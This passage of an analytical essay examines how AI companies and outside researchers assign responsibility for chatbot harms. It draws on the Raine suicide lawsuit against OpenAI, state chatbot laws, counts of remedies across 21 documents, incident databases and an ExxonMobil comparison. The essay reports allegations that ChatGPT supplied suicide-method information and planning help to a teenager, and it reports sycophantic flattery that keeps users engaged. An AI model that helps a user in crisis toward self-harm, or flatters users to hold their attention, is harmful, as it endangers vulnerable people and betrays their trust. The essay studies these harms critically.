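Testing single questions also can't show what happens over months of conversation. OpenAI tested long conversations separately in October 2025, choosing ones in which its models were likely to fail, and estimated that its latest models remained more than 95% reliable. By February 2026 it was also simulating extended conversations about mental health. OpenAI has since worked on "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise danger that becomes clear only over time, and users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies with and without them. This suggests that a safeguard against a rare harm need not make ChatGPT noticeably worse for other users.

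### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August. They allege that he first used ChatGPT for homework and later confided in it, and that it eventually gave him information about suicide methods and helped with planning. Their complaint calls his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

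OpenAI denied responsibility in its filing of 25 November. Its lawyers argued that a full reading of the conversations shows that ChatGPT did not cause the death. They wrote that ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had told it he had recurring suicidal thoughts years before he began using it, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

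In the passage that attracted most attention, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that, to the extent that the event had any "cause", the harm resulted at least partly from Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". A news report reposted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre gives this wording, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations* quotes the same list. OpenAI also pointed to its terms of use, which prohibited asking for advice about self-harm and told users not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source of facts.

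The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response "disturbing". He objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the way it had been programmed to act, PC Gamer reported.

On the day of the filing, OpenAI published *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025). The statement expresses sympathy for the family, says that the court needs "difficult facts" about Adam's mental health and circumstances, and describes OpenAI's continuing work on training. It does not mention misuse, so someone who read only the statement would not learn that OpenAI had also blamed Adam's use of the product.

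The two sides' numbers are less contradictory than they look. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam, and that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times. ChatGPT's total may include advice to call a crisis line. ChatGPT could also have recommended help 100 times and still given dangerous replies at other times, so the content of the conversations matters more than the counts.

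If the allegation about the flags is correct, retraining the model would address only part of the problem, because OpenAI already had a system that detected the danger and the failure also lay in how the flags were handled.

### Defective design, failure to warn and misuse

The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* includes claims of defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. Strict liability concerns the product and can apply even if its maker was careful, whereas negligence depends on the maker's conduct.

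In California, a plaintiff can establish that a design is defective by showing either that the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect or that the risks of its design outweighed the benefits. The second test resembles the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, since a court would have to consider how much less useful a safer ChatGPT would have been to its other users.

In a failure-to-warn claim, the family can argue that OpenAI knew, or should have known, about a danger that Adam and his parents would not have recognised, and that it did not adequately warn them.

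A company that loses a lawsuit over its model's design has a reason to change the model or add safeguards, while one that loses over inadequate warnings might keep the same model and add a notice. A notice seems a weak remedy for a teenager in crisis, though it could help parents decide whether to let their child use the product.

To decide what counts as misuse, researchers usually ask whether someone acted deliberately, whereas courts in product liability cases mainly ask whether the manufacturer could reasonably have foreseen the use. A chair maker, for example, should expect people to stand on chairs even if the label forbids it. Misuse can defeat a claim if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not have anticipated it. Even when it doesn't, a court may reduce the damages because the user was partly at fault.

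These rules give a defendant good reason to plead misuse early. Defendants also tend to list every defence that might apply in their first answer to a complaint, because they may lose the right to raise one they leave out, which explains the overlapping terms in OpenAI's filing. The passage is therefore poor evidence of what the company's researchers believe about why Adam died, and the family's allegations are not research findings either.

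The claim that such use was "unforeseeable" looks weak. OpenAI's terms prohibited it, so the company must have imagined it. If ChatGPT urged Adam more than 100 times to get help, that also suggests OpenAI had prepared it for users in his position. The October estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal intent came too late to show what OpenAI knew in April, but it will make the same argument harder to defend in cases about later deaths.

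OpenAI has a better argument on causation. Adam had been at risk before he used ChatGPT, and a court has to decide whether the chatbot affected what happened, not only whether its replies were bad. The experiment by Fang and colleagues can't settle that question for either side, because it followed adults for four weeks and measured average effects.

### More than one family

The Raine case is now one of many. In 2026, a California court coordinated lawsuits about ChatGPT and mental health so that one judge can handle the questions they share. The proceeding included 33 cases by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In November, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that the families were still finding out whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible at all.

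Many plaintiffs blame ChatGPT's design. One mother alleges that it led to her daughter's suicide, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that brings cases against technology companies, announced three more suits accusing OpenAI of negligence, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly accuse the company of claiming without good grounds that ChatGPT was safe. The states cite, for example, the app's rating as suitable for children aged 12 or 13 and over. This accusation lets the states focus on what OpenAI told parents, whereas a family suing over a death has to explain why that person died.

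The states also cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them engaged. In the March trial, people spent longer with the warmer voice, which supports part of this claim. But the trial doesn't show that OpenAI meant to make anyone dependent, and among people who used ChatGPT for equally long, those with the warmer voice were not more dependent.

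OpenAI has used a different defence in a case where a user harmed other people. A woman who sued over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The gunman's use fits the ordinary meaning of misuse much better than Adam Raine's does, because the safeguards were supposed to protect suicidal teenagers like Raine.

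### New duties for chatbot companies

Some states have passed laws on companion chatbots, which can sustain something like a personal relationship with a user. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services, and both set rules for telling users that they are talking to a machine. California's law also requires operators to remind children regularly to take a break, and it allows people injured by a violation to sue.

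These laws put duties on the company, but the remedies are mostly safeguards and disclosure. The Raine case shows that referrals alone are a poor measure of safety, because a chatbot can recommend a hotline and still give a harmful answer in the next message. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggested that telling users they are talking to a machine may not protect them much either.

Liability could create a broader incentive, since a company that pays for harm has a reason to find the cheapest way to prevent it, including changing the model. People disagree about how easily a company should have to pay. The law professor Ryan Calo thinks American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they consider AI socially useful, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. Plaintiffs would then have to prove negligence, which is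 difficult while the industry has few settled standards for reasonable care. Calo still expects negligence law to encourage better testing, as it has in computer security.

OpenAI's October post showed that retraining greatly reduced bad replies. This gives plaintiffs evidence that a safer design was possible, though OpenAI may not have intended that. OpenAI could answer that it needed time and new research to develop it. But if courts punished companies for publishing such improvements, companies might publish less.

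From December 2026, a new EU product-liability directive will make it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by defective commercial AI software. In the United States, Congress is divided over a "duty of care" to young users. A Senate bill would require the platforms it covers to take reasonable care when designing features that increase children's engagement, while the KIDS Act, which the House of Representatives has passed, has no such requirement. The Senate's approach would make companies share responsibility for the time children spend on their products, rather than leaving it entirely to the child.

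## How often company documents call for changes to the model

The remedy counts cover 21 documents. AI companies wrote 11 of them on their own. Those 11 contain 62 remedies, of which nine (15%) change a model. Another 13 add safeguards around the model, so the wide count, which includes both kinds, is 22 (35%).

Company staff and outsiders jointly wrote five more documents, including *Who's in Charge?* and the child-safety principles that Thorn published. The remaining five are independent. The table gives the number of distinct remedies in each document, regardless of whether its authors report them, ask for them or doubt them.

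| Document | Model | Safeguards | Accounts | Provenance and disclosure | Users and the public | Law and other institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marchal and colleagues (Google) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Marchal and Xu (Google) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| OpenAI, June 2026, influence operations | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI, August 2026, influence operations | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
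| OpenAI, October 2026, influence operations | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smith (Microsoft) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Guru and colleagues (Anthropic) | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| OpenAI, *Path to Astra* | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, January 2026, ceding judgement | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Anthropic, April 2026, personal guidance | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI, October 2025, sensitive conversations | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
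| **All company documents** | **9** | **13** | **15** | **9** | **6** | **10** |
| Goldstein and colleagues | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Thorn | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Sharma and colleagues | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fang and colleagues | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Phang and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **All joint documents** | **7** | **6** | **2** | **5** | **4** | **8** |
| Li and colleagues (2025) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
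| Hoffmann | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Moore and colleagues | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shi and colleagues | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| **All independent documents** | **4** | **9** | **2** | **5** | **6** | **10** |

A second table gives the totals with and without safeguards.

| | Company | Joint | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 11 | 5 | 5 |
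| All remedies | 62 | 32 | 36 |
| Narrow count (model only) | 9 (15%) | 7 (22%) | 4 (11%) |
| Wide count (model and safeguards) | 22 (35%) | 13 (41%) | 13 (36%) |
| Documents with at least one model change | 5 | 3 | 3 |

Companies and independent authors are surprisingly close on both counts. They differ much more on account bans and similar measures, which make up 15 of the companies' 62 remedies but only two of the independent authors' 36, and on the role of institutions. All five independent documents propose action by governments or other institutions, compared with two of the eleven company documents.

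The companies' own documents also differ widely in how often they call for model changes. The four reports by threat investigators, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, contain 18 remedies, none of which is a model change. Seven of the nine model changes are in *Path to Astra* and the three posts about how Claude and ChatGPT treat their users. The other two are in the paper by Google's researchers.

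### Reporting a change and recommending one

The companies in this sample quite often report changing their models, but they almost never ask anyone to make such changes. They describe eight of their nine model changes as done or under way. The ninth is the restriction of capabilities, which Google's researchers treated as a last resort. None of the eleven company documents simply recommends that developers change their models.

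Unlike the companies, independent authors can't retrain Claude or ChatGPT, so they have to ask for changes. They ask for three of the four model changes they mention, and Hoffmann describes the fourth as insufficient. Thorn and Sharma's team, whose documents are joint work, also ask for the changes they list.

Safeguards follow the same pattern. Of the 13 safeguards that companies discuss, they report ten as already implemented, call for two and describe one as insufficient. Independent authors discuss nine, calling for five and considering the other four inadequate by themselves.

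The label "done" relies on the companies' own accounts, and some are much better supported than others. OpenAI published test results for its October 2025 retraining, while Google's researchers remarked that unnamed developers were cleaning their training data.

### What 21 chosen documents cannot show

The 21 documents are not a random sample, so the percentages describe only them, and a margin of error like the one for the sample of Grok's images would be meaningless. A different selection could easily have changed the result. For example, the table omits O'Brien and colleagues' experiment on filtering biology out of training data and David Thiel's Stanford study of abuse images in training data. Including either would probably have raised the narrow count outside the companies.

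Small coding decisions also matter when the numbers are this low. Counting OpenAI's October 2025 retraining as one change instead of three would lower the companies' narrow count to seven of 60 remedies, or 12%. Counting Moore and colleagues' proposal about claims of sentience as training would raise the independent share to five of 36, or 14%. With both changes, the independent share would be slightly higher than the companies'. Reading Microsoft's endorsement of Thorn's principles as a promise to follow them would instead raise the companies' count from nine remedies to 12, or 18% of 65.

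Hoffmann's broad study strongly affects the independent total. Without it, the independent narrow count is two of 25 (8%) and the wide count is seven of 25 (28%).

No second coder has repeated the count, so its reliability is unknown. A zero means only that a document doesn't mention a model change. The company may have made one and described it elsewhere, or kept it private.

### Seventy-five documents about safety

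De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, read more company documents, but they asked how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use the idea of safety in public. They searched each company's website for seven words, including "harm", "responsibility" and "mitigation", and took the top 25 results from each site. The 75 documents, collected by July 2025, were 38 updates, 28 opinion pieces and nine help or research pages. They left out Microsoft because most of its material addressed other businesses.

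The researchers used critical discourse analysis, which examines how the wording of a text supports someone's authority. Two of them developed a set of labels for the content of passages, such as "developer responsibility", and for persuasive techniques, such as metaphors. One of the two applied the labels to every document. The team then compared the companies and looked for what the documents left out as well as what they said.

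The companies assign responsibility to several groups. Google wrote that "it is companies and developers who are at the frontline of defense", but it also wanted guidance from governments and civil society and set rules for users. OpenAI called for policymakers and AI providers to work together, and Anthropic urged governments to act promptly.

The companies were much vaguer about accountability, which De and colleagues define as the obligation to explain and justify harm that has occurred. Google listed its contributions to governance efforts without making clear who would face consequences when its AI harmed someone. It also advised governments to be cautious about liability, since the wrong rules might blame the wrong party or hold back innovation. In Porter and colleagues' terms, the companies said much more about duties than about liability. The researchers finished collecting documents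 before Raine's parents sued OpenAI, a dispute that later forced the company to discuss liability in court.

Some company documents mention changes to the model. OpenAI, for instance, wrote that it had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer after its initial training. But De and colleagues don't report how often any remedy appears. They also note that the documents often discuss models and platforms interchangeably, and their analysis doesn't separate the two. We therefore can't tell from their study whether companies prefer retraining to filters.

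De and colleagues describe their analysis as interpretive and say it can't be generalised. They are suspicious when companies spread responsibility across several parties, which seems fair where a company says nothing about its own liability. Another reader could see some of this as accurate, since harms usually have several causes and many independent authors also want several parties to act. Those reasons are a weaker defence of companies' silence about their own accountability.

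### Are the model changes in other papers?

Perhaps companies publish changes to their models in technical papers, which readers of a threat report never see. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for this. The study collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, with authors from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. With the help of an AI model, the team identified 1,178 papers about safety and reliability and sorted them into eight subjects. When a paper had authors from several institutions, the team divided the credit among those institutions.

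The companies' safety research increasingly concentrated on testing and alignment. Alignment here means making a model behave as people intend, usually through further training. Work on ethics and bias came mostly from universities. Only four papers in the collection dealt with moderation and filtering.

This is nearly the opposite of the threat reports, in which companies describe bans and classifiers but no retraining. However, the alignment category is broad. It includes work that makes a model more useful and research on models that might deceive their developers, so an alignment paper may have nothing to do with fraud or fake images. Testing, the other common subject, does not fix a problem by itself.

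Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words related to high-risk uses and harms, such as "hospital", "phishing", "persuasion" and "sycophancy". After adjusting for shared authorship, they found about 67 company papers and 217 university papers, or 4% and 6% of each group's generative AI papers. An appendix gives smaller adjusted totals of generative AI papers, which would raise the shares to about 5% and 7%.

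The gap between companies and universities is small, and the figures are rough. A keyword search misses a paper on suicidal users if its abstract contains none of the chosen words, and it picks up papers that are not about harm. Only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers counted as safety research. The shares for particular subjects are more informative. Universities published about 53 papers on misinformation and related problems, and the companies published about eight, a much wider gap than in their output as a whole.

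The search found six company papers and 16 university papers on behaviour such as flattery and persuasion, but none of them covered addiction or relationships with chatbots. It ended in March 2025, the month OpenAI and MIT published their studies of emotional dependence, and some company research has since covered that topic. The study also excluded system cards, the documents companies publish about the safety of a new model. These are an obvious place to report a model change, so excluding them makes the study a weaker test of what companies disclose.

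In *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?*, Aaronson and Moreno (2026) compared OpenAI, Google, xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. They read the companies' websites and technical documents such as system cards, and asked an older and a newer chatbot from each company five questions about users' rights and welfare.

Aaronson and Moreno thought the companies' technical documents said little about how they protect individual users and explained little about how developers redesign models to do so. The companies did describe training in general. OpenAI's documents, for example, discussed sycophancy and emotional dependence and named a training method for safer answers, so the criticism fits OpenAI less well than DeepSeek, whose documents did not mention users' welfare or rights. But Aaronson and Moreno found no clear connection between the terms users agree to and how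 developers train models. None of the four companies named a person accountable for responsible AI.

The chatbots' answers suggested that developers do change how they train the models. Newer versions generally described more specific procedures for users in distress, although DeepSeek's became vaguer. Newer versions also tended to place responsibility on people and organisations. GPT-5 answered that AI systems "don't have responsibilities in the moral or legal sense", and Grok 4 described responsibility as shared by developers, the organisations that deploy AI, and users.

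These answers are weak evidence of what the companies did. A chatbot has no reliable knowledge of its own training or its maker's policies, as Aaronson and Moreno acknowledge. For example, GPT-4o answered that OpenAI trains on conversations only if users opt in, while GPT-5 answered that OpenAI may do so unless they opt out. A more detailed answer could also come from newer text in the training data rather than a deliberate change to how the model treats people in distress. The researchers add that four companies are not a representative sample.

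Their own recommendations are all for policymakers, and none directly changes a model. The recommendations call for an official definition of responsible chatbot practice, a named person to deal with users' complaints, yearly evaluations by independent experts, a ban on government purchases from companies with poor records, and a prize for companies with good ones.

Companies seem to publish model changes outside their threat reports. OpenAI's three reports on influence operations contain none, while its announcement of GPT-6 Astra and its post on sensitive conversations contain five between them. The closest comparison on a single subject is between two documents on emotional reliance. The paper by Phang and colleagues contains no remedies, while OpenAI's later post reports retraining.

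But the model changes reported in other documents often concern different harms. None of OpenAI's documents in the table reports a training change aimed at covert propaganda, so the threat reports may not be omitting anything on that subject. A better test, which none of these studies ran, would look for a matching change in the documentation of a company's next models for each misuse it reports.

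### Who responds after an incident

Incident databases record what happened after a particular harm. Richards and colleagues examined 962 incidents and found 163 news items and other reports that the AI Incident Database had tagged as responses. The database's editors had meant the tag for official, voluntary statements by the system's developer or deployer, but about 97% of the tagged reports were something else. Many recorded what victims, parents, police or legislators had done. Others quoted a company that had commented only because a journalist or regulator asked.

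That leaves five official responses. Microsoft, for example, wrote a blog post after its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages in 2016. The maker of a security robot published a report after the machine collided with a toddler in a shopping centre. Google acknowledged that its Gemini chatbot had produced inaccurate historical pictures, including racially diverse Nazis, and said it was working on a fix. The companies said they intended to improve, but Richards and colleagues found that they did not say what they had learned or would do differently.

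One of the cases with the most responses had no known developer. In 2023, fake nude pictures of girls at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, reportedly circulated among students. The database has 21 tagged responses to this case, in which parents organised meetings, the school promised to educate students and the police investigated.

A much larger study gives a less bleak picture of what follows an incident, but it contains little about models. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, used an AI model to extract responses from news articles about 9,705 entries in three databases, and could classify the responses in 6,893 of them. Investigating the incident was the most common type of response in all three databases, followed by reporting it. Courts, police or regulators were involved in 34% to 45% of the classified entries, depending on the database.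 Somebody restricted or withdrew a system or feature in about a fifth to a quarter. Only 3% to 4% included an explicit denial of responsibility, though news articles seldom cover companies that stay silent.

The researchers had separate categories for aligning a model, engineering it to be safer and filtering its content. None of these was among the three most common types in any database. Developers may retrain their models after incidents more often than this suggests, because Popchanovska and colleagues warn that retraining and other internal fixes seldom reach the news, whereas lawsuits and fines usually do. They also used only one article for each entry, generally the first that the database listed, so if a company took three months to retrain a model, the retraining would probably not be counted. The same incident can also appear in more than one database, and an announced plan counts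 as a response even if nobody carried it out.

Companies might also describe harm linked to their AI in financial filings. Companies listed in the United States have to tell investors about important risks and can be liable for misleading them. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched 1,901 AI incidents with filings the companies involved made before and after. For half the incidents, the company disclosed that type of risk neither beforehand nor in its next regular filing. The filings covered the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, which include errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the news media or democratic processes.

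Companies first disclosed the relevant risk after the incident in only about 5% of cases, and they reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves. Allmendinger and colleagues' results show that even documents with legal force leave out much of the harm that outsiders record. The study covered the disclosure of risks, not remedies, so it doesn't show how often companies changed a model.

### Whom experts and the public hold responsible

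Experts put most of the responsibility on developers and governments. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) was a Delphi study, a survey in which experts can usually revise their answers after seeing what others think. Its 272 participants rated how responsible different groups were for addressing each of 24 risks, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). Developers of general-purpose models received median ratings of 4 or 5 on nearly every risk. Governments, regulators and standards bodies scored about as high on most risks, while users and the people affected by AI received moderate ratings at most.

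One participant rated developers highest because they decide a model's design and default settings. Another thought governance bodies were essential until companies' incentives matched the public interest. However, some participants were apparently thinking about harm to AI systems themselves and others about harm to people.

Americans gave a broadly similar answer in a 2026 survey by Li and colleagues, naming governments and AI companies far more often than end users. They mentioned the general public in 7.1% of answers, usually as people who could put pressure on companies or governments. Of the participants, 29.5% wanted several parties to work together.

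Participants tended to expect governments and companies to address problems that begin before a product reaches its users, such as the way developers collect data or a lack of guardrails. They expected users to check what a chatbot tells them and to avoid relying on it too much. The survey asked who should address possible harms, not who deserves the blame for them. Meta funded part of the research.

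Other surveys have produced different results, partly because they asked different questions. Li and colleagues cite a study by David and colleagues in which American adults generally assigned more responsibility for governing AI to governments and individuals than to corporations. In another study, by Lima and colleagues, people overwhelmingly blamed either the developers or the users of an algorithm that had caused harm. The public therefore does not always excuse users.

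Someone who wants an AI company to act may want a retrained model, a better filter or a clearer warning on the screen, so naming the company does not amount to demanding changes to the model. When Li and colleagues asked what could go wrong in an everyday situation, most participants mentioned poor or invented answers, and few mentioned how developers collect and use training data.

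## Why company and independent authors place remedies differently

Company and independent authors differ more over account bans and the role of institutions than over changes to the model. Company documents also differ a lot from one another. At least five explanations are plausible, and each leads to a different prediction.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Commercial interest and fear of liability | Companies avoid remedies that reduce sales or imply fault, especially in court and in publicity |
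| The authors' jobs | Teams within one company differ, and each writes about the remedies it controls |
| The evidence each side can see | Companies write about accounts, outsiders about victims and institutions, and authors who get the other side's evidence change their emphasis |
| Review before publication | Embarrassing findings are missing from company documents, or weaker there |
| The harm itself | Both sides agree about a given harm, and model changes concentrate where the model's own output does the damage |

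### Jobs and evidence

Authors' jobs explain much of where they place remedies. OpenAI's threat investigators reported no model changes, but its documents about GPT-6 Astra and about users in distress described some. The same investors and lawyers stand behind all of OpenAI's publications, so a general commercial motive can't explain why they differ. A researcher at a policy institute can't ban accounts or retrain ChatGPT, but she can brief legislators.

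But a company also decides which of its teams publish, and investigators may ask their colleagues privately for changes to the model.

Access to evidence probably explains why company and independent authors differ over bans. Strauss and colleagues note that only the companies have logs of users' conversations, internal reports on safety incidents, fine-tuning data and internal test results. Only someone with the logs can trace a batch of propaganda posts to a particular account.

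Moore's and Sharma's teams both studied real conversations and asked more of developers than of users, so access to conversations doesn't seem to make authors blame users. The companies also have the training data, but their threat reports don't discuss it.

### Money, lawsuits and review

Commercial interest is harder to test because it can favour either outcome. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have economic reasons not to study or publicise findings that could slow the adoption of their products or invite regulation. They observed in 2025 that companies' occasional disclosures dealt almost entirely with malicious use and ignored profit-driven uses that might do equal harm. OpenAI has since published figures on users in distress, and Anthropic has published studies of flattery, so that observation is less true now.

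Flattery brings users back, so a company that cared only about usage would leave it alone, but Anthropic has worked to reduce it. Moonshot chose to release a model that was worse at hacking. Perhaps both companies were protecting themselves from regulators and bad publicity. But if commercial interest can explain both changing a model and leaving it alone, it is little help in predicting which a company will do.

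The evidence better supports a narrower explanation, that commercial interest affects how and where a company presents a remedy. The clearest cases of blaming users came from X's safety account during a scandal and from OpenAI's lawyers in court. Google's and Anthropic's blog posts also left out points from the underlying papers that reflected less well on the companies' own models.

Review before publication could produce the same pattern. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) write that scientists at technology companies generally work under non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish. They cite four Meta employees who told Congress that the company had deleted evidence of risks to children, and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to gather sensitive data about children using its virtual-reality devices. Meta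 replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also knew of no published Facebook study of a failed measure against hate speech, although some of the company's measures have presumably failed.

Those examples come from social media. In the AI cases, Google's and Anthropic's papers both include some unwelcome findings that the posts omitted. This is evidence against strict censorship of research papers, although any study that a company had suppressed entirely would be missing from the comparison.

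### When the remedy lies outside the model

Authors may also place remedies outside the model because those remedies work best for some harms. That would explain why independent authors often agree with the companies. Hoffmann, Li's team, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who have no model to sell, also look mainly outside the model for remedies against misuse. Most of the companies' model changes concern hacking or the way a chatbot treats its users, where the model's answer can do the damage directly.

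Child abuse images are the main exception. The image itself is the harm, yet Microsoft's paper proposed no change to any model. The paper was written to persuade lawmakers, which explains the omission better than the nature of the harm does.

### How an oil company wrote about its customers

Other industries have faced the same choice between blaming a product and blaming its users. In *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications*, Supran and Oreskes (2021) compared 180 documents by Exxon, Mobil and ExxonMobil, which the two companies formed when they merged in 1999: 76 advertorials (paid advertisements in the style of editorials) from The New York Times, 72 peer-reviewed papers and 32 internal documents.

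They looked for terms that were much more common in one group of documents than in another. One measure, the frequency score, divides a term's rate in one group by the sum of its rates in both, so equal use gives 0.5. "Demand" occurs 40 times in 34,141 words of advertorials and 21 times in 69,802 words of internal documents, for a score of 0.80. They also tested the differences for statistical significance, used software to group words into topics, and analysed by hand how the advertorials framed climate change.

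Supran and Oreskes conclude that ExxonMobil's advertorials presented climate change as a result of customers' demand for energy, whereas its private and academic documents more often traced it to fossil fuels. "Consumers" appears 21 times in the advertorials and never in the internal documents, while "fossil fuel combustion" appears once in the advertorials and 48 times in the internal documents. A 2007 advertorial advised readers to improve their petrol mileage and check their home's emissions.

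In 2018 a lawyer for five oil companies, including ExxonMobil, made the same argument in court, attributing emissions to "the way people are living their lives". The judge who dismissed the case asked whether it would be fair to "ignore our own responsibility" and blame the suppliers.

The comparison has the same weakness as the remedy counts, because the documents were written for different audiences. An advertisement for newspaper readers will mention consumers more often than a memo between engineers, even if the company has nothing to hide. Supran and Oreskes found a similar contrast in the company's main climate reports, but those were also written for the public. They acknowledge that consumer demand is part of the problem. Still, they had internal documents to compare with the public ones, and nobody has a comparable collection for the AI companies.

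### Remedies for individuals and remedies for systems

In *The i-frame and the s-frame*, the behavioural scientists Chater and Loewenstein (2023) criticise a line of research they had helped to build. They had spent about two decades looking for ways to help people make better choices. They call this approach the i-frame, for "individual", and contrast it with the s-frame, for the system of rules and institutions in which people choose. Calorie labels are an i-frame response to obesity, while a sugar tax is an s-frame response.

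They think corporations promote individual remedies because these pose little threat to business. In their view, behavioural scientists then design and test such remedies in good faith, but the results are disappointing and the search for individual remedies diverts attention from regulation. In the early 2000s, for instance, the oil company BP promoted a personal carbon footprint calculator, which nearly 300,000 people used in 2004.

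There is fairly good evidence that individual remedies often achieve little. Two American "nudge units", which test small changes meant to steer people without limiting their choices, ran 126 randomised trials on 23 million people. The average effect was 1.4%, compared with 8.7% in nudge trials published in academic journals.

The evidence that remedies aimed at individuals weaken support for regulation is mixed. In experiments by Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, people who heard about a nudge towards green energy became less willing to support a carbon tax, though their support rose when they learned how little the nudge would achieve. But a meta-analysis of environmental behaviour that Chater and Loewenstein cite found only a small negative effect on support for policy. Promoting AI literacy might also weaken support for rules on how companies design models, but this is a guess, because the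 experiments concerned climate policy.

The journal published many replies to Chater and Loewenstein. Their response, *Where next for behavioral public policy?* (2023), reports that Hallsworth, Sunstein and Thaler considered their concerns misplaced or overstated. Sunstein dismissed their account of corporate behaviour as a "conspiracy theory". Chater and Loewenstein answered that companies need not conspire if each one lobbies for its own interests. Hertwig (2023), in *The real cause of our complicity*, agreed that the field had become complicit with corporations, but blamed its preoccupation with human weakness.

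Bright, Parry and Thoma, in *The Influence of Private Interests on Research in Behavioural Public Policy*, thought the criticism should go further. Private money can bias the results of research as well as the choice of questions. For example, an industry can keep a debate going by funding research that uses unreliable methods. They also pointed out that Chater and Loewenstein's advice to fellow researchers, to be aware of the problem and resist it, was itself a remedy aimed at individuals. They would rather find ways to shield research from private influence.

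In their response, Chater and Loewenstein say that social problems persist either because nobody has found a solution that everyone can accept, or because someone powerful benefits from the problem and blocks reform. In AI misuse, propagandists' comments about electricity prices fit the first explanation, because honest users ask for the same text. Grok's editing of photographs fits the second. X restricted it, at least partly, 16 days after launch, so it could have done so before.

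### How far the comparison fits AI

In the Tech Policy Press essay *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) accuse AI companies of moving responsibility onto users. Their examples include ChatGPT's notice telling people to check important information, Character.AI's reminder that its characters are not real people, and Replika's warning that its AI is not equipped to give advice. They accept that such notices may be sensible, but object that the notices leave the product's design unchanged. They don't excuse individual misuse, but they want new laws, and they want companies to develop AI more ethically, withdraw harmful products and pay compensation.

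Maitra and colleagues argue persuasively that notices can't do much for users when the product is designed to keep them talking. But they offer selected examples rather than a count. Their essay appeared in November 2025, a month after OpenAI reported retraining ChatGPT for sensitive conversations, and doesn't mention the retraining.

The analogy with oil is also limited, because an oil company can't change petrol after selling it, and petrol releases carbon dioxide even when customers use it as intended. OpenAI can update ChatGPT for all its users at once, and AI companies often announce such changes, since a safer model is also a selling point. They therefore have less need than an oil company to argue that only customers can solve the problem.

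The users also differ. A man who clones a young woman's voice to defraud her father deserves blame in a way that someone driving to work does not, and naming him as the culprit is not a distraction. The analogy with cars fits better when a chatbot flatters people who use it as intended. It also fits open models, because a developer can't recall the copies that people have downloaded.

### Biases on the other side

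Independent authors have aims of their own. Supran and Oreskes describe their study as relevant to lawsuits and activism against fossil fuel companies. Tech Justice Law brings cases against the companies it criticises. The Center for Countering Digital Hate used a broad definition of "sexualised" in its study of Grok. None of this makes their evidence wrong, but a campaign group benefits from reporting a large number, so its definitions are worth checking carefully.

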